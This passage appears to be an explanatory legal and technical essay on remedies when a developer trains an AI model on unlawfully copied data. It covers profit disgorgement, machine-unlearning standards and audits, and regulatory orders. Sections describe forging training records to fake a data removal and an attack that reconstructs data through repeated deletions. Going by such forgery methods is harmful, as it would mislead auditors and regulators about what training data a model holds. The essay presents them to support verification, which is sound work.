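Robert Stevens, a legal scholar at Oxford, prefers Lord Briggs's account of the duty but regrets that Lord Briggs also justified the duty by deterrence. Lord Leggatt was sceptical of punishment as an aim. He asked why, if the aim were to punish disloyalty, courts should not take three times the profit.

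### Did the court reject a but-for test?

Wilde argues that the majority mostly rejected the claim that the defendants could have resigned earlier. That claim describes a course of action they never took, not what would probably have happened without the breach. Wilde compares it to someone charged with assault saying that the victim would have agreed to the blow if asked, which, even if true, would not change the fact that the assault caused the bruise.

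The argument for paying half was closer to a real but-for test, and Wilde thinks the court should have considered it separately. Lord Leggatt did respond to it, using the same idea of a minimal correction that Robertson applies to careless drivers. In his corrected version, the defendants resign and leave the opportunity alone, so they earn nothing from it. Wilde replies that this corrects too much, because only taking the opportunity without consent was wrongful, and the defendants should still be free to negotiate for a share. But Wilde notes that the trial judge's finding about an equal split assumed they had stayed in their jobs.

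Wilde has a good point about the correction, but the proposed result would weaken the deterrent. Wilde says that losing half the profit, about $90 million, would be deterrent enough, but the defendants would keep the other half, which is as much as they would have earned honestly. Breaking the rule would therefore leave them no worse off if they were caught and double their profit if they were not. The actual order left them with about $45 million, less than they would have made by following the rule. According to the case note, the defendants would have lost even under a but-for test, though that depends on accepting Lord Leggatt's correction.

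### A developer with no right to its data

None of these cases concerned AI, so applying them to training data is an argument by analogy. Copyright, privacy and contract law have their own rules about remedies, and a court might not follow any of this reasoning.

Suppose the invented company had no right to copy the forum. People now ask the chatbot questions that they used to ask on the forum, which costs the forum's owner $5 million in advertising. The owner would have sold the company a licence for $6 million. The compensation depends on what would otherwise have happened:

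| Without the wrongful copying | Owner's position in that case | Owner's actual position | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company buys a licence, and visitors still leave | $1 million gain | $5 million loss | $6 million |
| The company leaves the forum out, and visitors stay | No change | $5 million loss | $5 million |
| The company builds an equally good chatbot from lawful text, and visitors leave anyway | $5 million loss | $5 million loss | Nothing |

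The last row covers the defence that the company would have built the same model anyway. Following Wright, a court should accept this only if the company proves that it almost certainly would have done so. A replacement dataset that the company had already bought and tested would be good evidence. Showing only that such text was available would not be enough, just as it didn't help Anthropic that it could have obtained its pirated books lawfully. The defence should also fail if the company would have replaced the data with posts copied from another forum without permission, because Wright compares what happened with a world in which nobody does wrong. If the company says it would have bought a licence, it admits that it owes the licence fee.

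The majority's approach in *Nova* works fairly well for measuring the company's gain from training data. The non-infringing option is the same chatbot trained on lawful text in place of the forum's. If the actual chatbot earns $100 million and this reference model would have earned $92 million, the gain from the forum's data is $8 million. Under Justice Côté's approach, the company could instead try to prove that it would have used its computers for a translation service and earned $97 million, which would reduce the gain to $3 million. That figure may be right about the company's finances, but it doesn't measure what the data contributed to the model.

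If the reference model is just as profitable as the actual one, the company is in the same position as Schmeiser, who infringed a patent but gained nothing from it. This will probably be common for small sources. It becomes a problem when a company has copied 1,000 forums and leaving out any one of them would have made no difference. Suppose the chatbot earned $100 million but would have earned only $40 million without any of the forums. A separate comparison for each forum would show no gain, although copying them all earned the company $60 million. A court should compare the actual model with one that lacks all the wrongly copied data, and then divide the $60 million among the owners.

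The reference model needs a release date as well as a list of training data, because a company might have been able to build an equally good model lawfully, but only a year later, after negotiating licences. The data then gave it a year's head start, and some of the users it gained in that year may stay long after it has replaced the model. The profits from those users are much like Nova's springboard profits. So even if the company is right that it could have built an equally good model lawfully, it may still have a large gain to hand over.

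*Rukhadze* applies much more narrowly, because a developer that copies a public website doesn't normally owe the site's owner a fiduciary's loyalty. A closer parallel would be a director of the forum's company who secretly takes its archive and trains a rival chatbot on it. The director could not keep the profit by showing that the company would have sold the archive if asked, or that other text would have worked as well. It is less clear whether the rule covers a business that trains on its clients' confidential files. Justice Côté cited a Canadian case in which deterrence carried less weight because the person who misused confidential information was not a fiduciary.

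Even for the director, somebody has to decide which profits came from the archive. Lord Briggs's test is whether a profit owes its existence to a significant extent to the misused property or information. If the archive was a tiny part of the training data, the chatbot's profits might not meet that test. A reference model trained without the archive would help show how much the archive contributed. However, the director could not use that model to argue that the profits would have been made anyway.

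## What a corrected model must match

Suppose a regulator orders the invented company to correct its chatbot because the company had no right to use the forum scrape. Before anyone can judge whether the company has complied, somebody has to choose a standard. Four are in use:

- Retraining: the corrected model could just as easily have come from training without the forum.
- Behaviour: the corrected model answers as a named reference model would, whatever its weights are.
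- Safety: the corrected model shows the harmful behaviour no more often than a stated limit.
- Deletion: the company no longer has the model.

The table applies the first three to the chatbot. The reference model is the chatbot retrained without the forum, and the safety limit is 4%.

| What the company does | Retraining | Behaviour | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains without the forum | Met | Met | Not met (12%) |
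| Changes nothing | Not met | Met for harmful advice (12% in both) | Not met (12%) |
| Retrains without the forum or the vendor dataset | Not met | Not met | Met (2%) |
| Trains the chatbot to refuse questions about doses | Not met | Not met | Met, if the refusals hold |

Retraining without the forum is a perfect correction by the retraining standard, but harmful advice stays at 12% because the vendor's posts are enough to produce it. The two changes that make users safer both fail that standard. Deleting the chatbot would stop the advice only until the company trained a replacement on the vendor dataset.

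### The (ε, δ) criterion

The usual formal version of the retraining standard comes from differential privacy. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, state it for a correction method U that receives the trained model, the data and the part to remove. U meets the criterion if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ S] + δ

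and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, correcting a model and retraining it give exactly the same range of models with the same probabilities. A larger ε allows the probabilities to differ by a larger factor, and δ allows for rare exceptions.

For the chatbot, let S be the set of models that give harmful advice less than 5% of the time. Suppose retraining without the forum produces such a model once in 1,000 runs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the criterion allows the correction method to produce one at most 2.7 times in 1,000. A method that reliably fixed the advice would therefore violate the criterion, which requires the corrected chatbot to be about as harmful as the retrained one.

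The criterion applies to a method, not a single model, so nobody can check it by examining one corrected chatbot. It must also name the training procedure. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a definition that requires only that some procedure, not necessarily the developer's own, gives similar results when applied to the remaining data. A method that replaces the network's weights with random ones would pass with ε = 0, because a procedure that ignores its data also gives random weights. The criterion is therefore useful only alongside a test that the model still works.

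Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit that can show a method's ε to be larger than its developer claims. In a simplified version, the auditor prepares ten batches of data, adds a random five to the training set, and has the method remove them again. There are 252 ways to choose five batches from ten. If removal is perfect, the model contains no trace of the choice, and the auditor can name the right five only by luck, 1 time in 252. Otherwise the chance of success is at most

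e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 251)

The 2 is there because each corrected model may differ from the retrained one by ε, so two corrected models may differ from each other by 2ε. Ignoring sampling error, an auditor who names the right five half the time has shown that ε is at least about 2.8. The real audit uses the same reasoning but lets the auditor skip uncertain batches and earn credit for partly correct guesses.

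In audits on small photographs and Shakespeare's text, two methods with mathematical guarantees had very small lower bounds on ε, which gave no reason to doubt them. Popular methods without guarantees, such as further training on the remaining data or training the model to do badly on the removed data, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. At ε = 50, something that retraining produces once in a billion billion runs could happen every time. The audit can expose a bad method but can't confirm a good one, because a low bound may just mean that the auditor guessed poorly. It also requires many rounds of training and correction, which rules it out for a large chatbot.

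### Scores that improve while the model remembers

Most researchers test behaviour instead, often by checking whether the model still gives certain answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such tests can mislead. (The "reference" in the title is a fixed answer or classifier, not a reference model.) The paper uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. TOFU's "forget quality" score compares how a corrected model and a retrained one rate paraphrases of the right answer against wrong answers. The score is the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, so 0 is ideal, and −5 means that chance would produce a difference this large about once in 100,000 times.

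When Cho and colleagues tried to remove 1% of the data from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the score rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still answered questions about the removed authors word for word. When they calculated the score with the original answers instead of paraphrases, it fell to −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure, but a researcher comparing methods could easily mistake the rise for progress.

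Image models had a similar problem. Cho and colleagues retrained a model without pictures in Van Gogh's style and then asked for that style. The retrained model gave its pictures a different but consistent look, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, and did so again with other training seeds. Two corrected models scored 98% and 100% on a test of whether a classifier failed to recognize Van Gogh's style. But their pictures had no consistent style, so the models didn't behave like one that had never been trained on his style.

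Their alternative score, FADE, draws answers from both models and measures how surprising each model finds the other's:

FADE = average of log(p_ref/p_cor) over the reference model's answers + average of log(p_cor/p_ref) over the corrected model's answers

where p_ref and p_cor are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. By this measure, many correction methods moved the model further from the retrained one than it had been before.

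FADE is a better test of whether a corrected model behaves like the retrained one, but a model can pass that test and still be unsafe. Suppose we classify each of the chatbot's answers only as dangerous or safe, and the model retrained without the forum gives dangerous answers 12% of the time. An uncorrected chatbot with the same 12% rate gets a perfect FADE of 0, while one corrected to 2% gets a worse score of 0.19. Calculating FADE also requires the retrained model, which developers usually hope to avoid training.

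### Naming the reference model

Yoon and colleagues propose that anyone claiming to have removed the influence of data should name a reference model and explain where it came from. If retraining from scratch is too expensive, they would accept a stand-in, such as repeating only the affected stage, retraining at a smaller scale, or using the best checkpoint from before the data came in. The developer should say what the stand-in fails to capture. An early checkpoint, for example, lacks all later training.

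Evaluators would then compare the corrected model with the reference model in three ways. First, they would test both on new tasks that depend on a skill the removed data may have taught. If a company removes worked solutions to maths problems, for example, the tasks should be unfamiliar maths problems. Second, they would try to bring the behaviour back in both models with a little harmless fine-tuning. If the corrected model relearns it much faster than the reference model, it probably never lost the knowledge. Third, if the data was deliberately poisoned, they would test directly for the behaviour the poison was meant to cause.

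Yoon and colleagues think a corrected model should still be able to answer a question if the reference model can answer it from other data, so a lower score isn't always better. This makes their proposal good for claims about data, but it can't replace a safety limit, because a chatbot that gives exactly as much dangerous advice as its reference model would pass every test.

### When the removal is real and the test misses it

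Tests can also miss a removal that is complete. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models, leaving out one example at a time, so that they knew each removal was complete. A standard test missed many of these removals once they limited how often it could raise a false alarm. The average score hid these failures because it looked better than chance.

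For 7.8% of the examples, the test succeeded only after Luo and colleagues gave it internal activity beyond the part that directly determines the model's answers. In one case, they expanded the test from 36 measurements to 256 and found a direction in which the retrained model was almost five standard deviations from models that had kept the example.

They also prove a limit on any test that scores each removal with a weighted sum of the same measurements. Suppose there are n examples, and the score for each one must respond to other removals at most ρ times as strongly as to its own. The number of independent measurements must then be at least

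n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For the 1,000 dosing posts and ρ = 0.1, that is 91. A handful of questions about doses could not do the job.

Partial removals are even harder to detect. Suppose a request covers posts 1 and 2, and the measurements after removing both are halfway between those after removing 1 and 3 and those after removing 2 and 3. The score for the full removal is then the average of the scores for the two partial removals, so it can't be high when both of those are low. A test could easily distinguish the full removal from one that left both posts in place, but fail to distinguish it from one that left only one.

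If a test can't detect the removal of a single dosing post, an injured user loses nothing, because removing one post doesn't change the chatbot's advice. But the company could then ignore a request from someone with a legal right to have the post removed, and nobody would be able to tell.

### Why weights cannot prove that data are gone

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that examining a finished model's weights cannot prove that a developer removed data, because training with the data and training without it can lead to the same weights. In the usual form of training, each update depends only on the average effect of a batch. In the one-weight model from earlier, which learns the average of some numbers, a batch of 14 and 4 moves the weight exactly as far as a batch of 8 and 10. A developer who had to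 remove the 14 could therefore leave the model unchanged and claim to have trained it on 8 and 10.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they found batches that closely imitated others on standard image models. They conclude that a developer can make a checkable claim only about the procedure it followed, and must keep a record that outsiders can audit. The record lists the checkpoints, batches and settings, so that a verifier can repeat each update and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

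Later work suggests that forging a convincing record is much harder than this implies. A repeated update never matches perfectly on different hardware, because computers round numbers slightly differently, so a forgery might go undetected if its errors were as small as these rounding differences. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the differences for several kinds of network in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets a strict threshold would catch them. They also describe a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues to accept no error at all, which is possible only when the verifier has the original hardware and software.

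*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) explains why good forgeries are rare. Under certain conditions, the share of possible data points that imitate a given update to within a tolerance t shrinks at least as fast as t^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is usually much smaller. With d = 100 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter reduces the bound by a factor of 10⁴⁹. A forger would have to search for very unusual data, which statistical tests on the batches could detect.

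These replies defend audits of full records, so they support Thudi and colleagues' main conclusion. They also don't cover the simplest forgery, which relies on duplicate data. If the vendor dataset contains an exact copy of a forum post, the company can claim that every update used the vendor's copy, and repeating the updates will confirm the claim with no error. Only purchase records and download logs could show that the company used the copy from the forum.

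Cryptography might let a company prove its claim without revealing its data or weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes separate proofs that a model was trained as stated, that the developer carried out a removal, and that a given item is not in the training set. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. But according to *ZK-APEX* (2025), proofs of unlearning have so far verified full retraining, which makes them impractical. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) drops the comparison with retraining and proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the removed information, which an auditor can check without a retrained model.

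### Retraining can expose the people who stay

Some critics accept that retraining removes data but doubt that it is the right ideal. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show that retraining can harm people who never asked for a deletion. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, which is 40. The person earning 60 withdraws, and the company recalculates the median from the remaining four, using the lower of the two middle values. It now publishes 30, which is somebody else's salary.

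A median reveals an exact salary even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that is safe until deletions begin. A company counts how often each item appears in its data, then publishes how many of the counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, with a little noise added for privacy. An attacker has contributed 300 copies of an item and wants to know whether the secret data contain one too. The attacker deletes two copies, which leaves 299 (remainder 2) if the item is in the secret data and 298 (remainder 1) if it isn't. Testing many items at once overcomes the noise. Deleting a third copy of each returns the remainders to their starting values, so the attacker can then test a different combination. With enough rounds, the attacker can reconstruct the secret data.

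That version needs very many deletions. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for another task, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset if the company retrains perfectly after each deletion. They propose a different standard: someone who knows the original model and the deleted records should learn nothing more about the remaining data from later versions of the model.

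The attack depends on a task designed for it and on publishing a new result after each deletion. A chatbot developer that groups deletion requests and releases a new model twice a year gives an attacker far less information. Cohen and colleagues also say that many existing methods may still be safe. Their standard protects people whose data remains, but it doesn't limit how much influence the deleted data may keep, so it works better as an extra condition than as a replacement for retraining.

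### Removing data does not control what a model produces

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) objects that removing data from a model doesn't guarantee anything about its answers. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included personal photographs from places like Disney World but no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can still draw a recognizable Mickey. Similarly, a chatbot trained without any of a person's records might infer that person's illness from the records of similar people once a user supplies the person's address and age.

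Blocking the answers has the opposite weakness, because the information stays in the system. A filter that stops dangerous doses has to recognize them, and its developer would probably train it on examples. If a company had to remove every dosing post from everything it owns, it might have to give up the filter that protects its users.

Yoon and colleagues reply that retraining is meant only to remove the influence of particular data. If a retrained model can still draw Mickey from licensed photographs, it is doing what a model without the unlicensed pictures would do. They are right, but this means that retraining may not stop a model from drawing Mickey. A studio that wants no more pictures of Mickey should therefore ask for a behavioural standard.

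Bogen and colleagues also doubt that a retrained model can settle who caused a copyright infringement, because copies of a work can remain in the training data and training involves randomness. A company might retrain without an artist's work, get a similar picture, and say that the work made no difference. It shouldn't be able to rely on that argument unless it has traced the work's descendants and trained several models.

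### No retroactive cure

A third objection is that correction comes too late. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that a corrected model's answers are statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the disputed works. It argues that the developer is still liable, because copying the works completed the infringement. Similarly, a thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft. A developer can also be liable under a contract, for instance if it trains a commercial model on data licensed only for research.

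This is right about the past, and the judge in the Anthropic case took the same view of pirated books. But a court also has to decide what the developer may do from now on, and a corrected model is relevant to that. Utsunomiya and colleagues themselves recommend that developers save frequent checkpoints, so that they can return to one from before the disputed data and continue training without that data, as the retraining standard requires.

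They also assume more than the law they rely on supports. They treat training on copyrighted works without permission as infringement, but the court in the Anthropic case held that the training was fair use. They also argue that a model's weights may be an unlawful copy. Bogen and colleagues report that US courts had so far rejected the claim that models are derivative works of their training data. In November 2025, two European courts disagreed on the related question of whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The Munich Regional Court held, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, that OpenAI's models contained reproducible copies of song lyrics. The High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. Both were first-instance decisions, and they concerned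 different models. If weights count as copies only when someone can extract the works from them, a correction that reliably prevents extraction could end the infringement, though it wouldn't remove liability for earlier infringement.

### What regulators have asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app, and the commission accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Everalbum had mixed users' faces with faces from public datasets, so the order covered models whose ability came in large part from lawful data. Later settlements with the weight-loss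 company WW International, the doorbell-camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had similar terms.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a more gradual approach in *Opinion 28/2024*. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, restrict the use of the model, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. The opinion also allows a kind of cure for future use if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. If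 the model's later use involves no personal data, the EU's privacy law doesn't apply to that use, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect it.

The EU's AI Act points towards a safety standard for corrected models. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, note that high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and that any remaining risk must be acceptable. A developer could meet these duties without matching a retrained model if removing only some of its mislabelled data improved accuracy enough. But Marino and colleagues think that changing a model later could not cure a breach of the Act's separate rules on training data. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

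The Anthropic settlement is the mildest of these remedies, since it required the company to destroy pirated files but not any model. Applied to the invented chatbot, the approaches would lead to very different results:

| Approach | What it compares the company with | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum order | A company with no model that used the data | The company deletes the chatbot. A replacement trained on the vendor dataset would still give harmful advice 12% of the time. |
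| *Opinion 28/2024*, anonymous model | A model that doesn't reveal personal data | The chatbot can stay if nobody can get the forum users' details out of it. Its medical advice is irrelevant. |
| AI Act, if the chatbot counted as high-risk | A model that is accurate and safe enough | The company has to reduce the 12%, by whatever method works. |
| Anthropic settlement | The same model, without the files | The company deletes the scrape and keeps the chatbot. |

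### Is deleting a model proportionate?

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, accepts in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that ordering a company to delete a model can deter wrongdoing and stop continuing harm. But he objects that the remedy currently applies however little the unlawful data contributed to the model. A company could lose a model worth billions because of a few files that made no difference to it. He recommends that courts first weigh the factors they traditionally consider before granting an injunction: how much the defendant knew and was to blame, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

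The case for deleting the model rests on incentives. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that if a company has to delete only its files, it keeps the ability it gained from them, and taking data without permission becomes a sensible business strategy. They add that deleting files doesn't remove the company's head start in the market. This is a strong argument against ordering only the deletion of files, but a weaker one for deleting the model, because a court can also take away the profits from the head start, as with Nova's springboard profits.

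In the earlier example, the forum's data accounted for $8 million of the chatbot's $100 million profit. Deleting the chatbot would cost the company far more than it gained from the forum, and would take a useful product from users who did nothing wrong. The loss would also depend on factors unrelated to the wrongdoing, such as how much other data the company had used to train the same model. A company that trained a small model only on stolen posts would lose less than one that trained an enormous model on a few stolen posts and a lot of other data.

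Deletion is easier to justify when the model depends mainly on the unlawful data, when the company knew it was using the data unlawfully, or when the model itself is the continuing harm. A face recognition system built mainly from photos that people never agreed to share might meet all three conditions.

In most other cases, a court could order deletion but suspend the order while the company trains a replacement without the data. The deadline has to leave enough time for retraining. California's privacy law normally gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, while training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days. Bogen and colleagues note that some privacy laws make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort. Grouping requests would also help, since one retraining run can handle thousands of them.

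A suspended order would work only if the company could show that it had retrained the model. The new model's weights wouldn't prove this, so the court should require a training record that an outside auditor can check. If the company can't produce one, the court should let the deletion go ahead. If the complaint also concerns dangerous advice, the order should set a separate limit on it, because a faithfully retrained chatbot could still give such advice 12% of the time.
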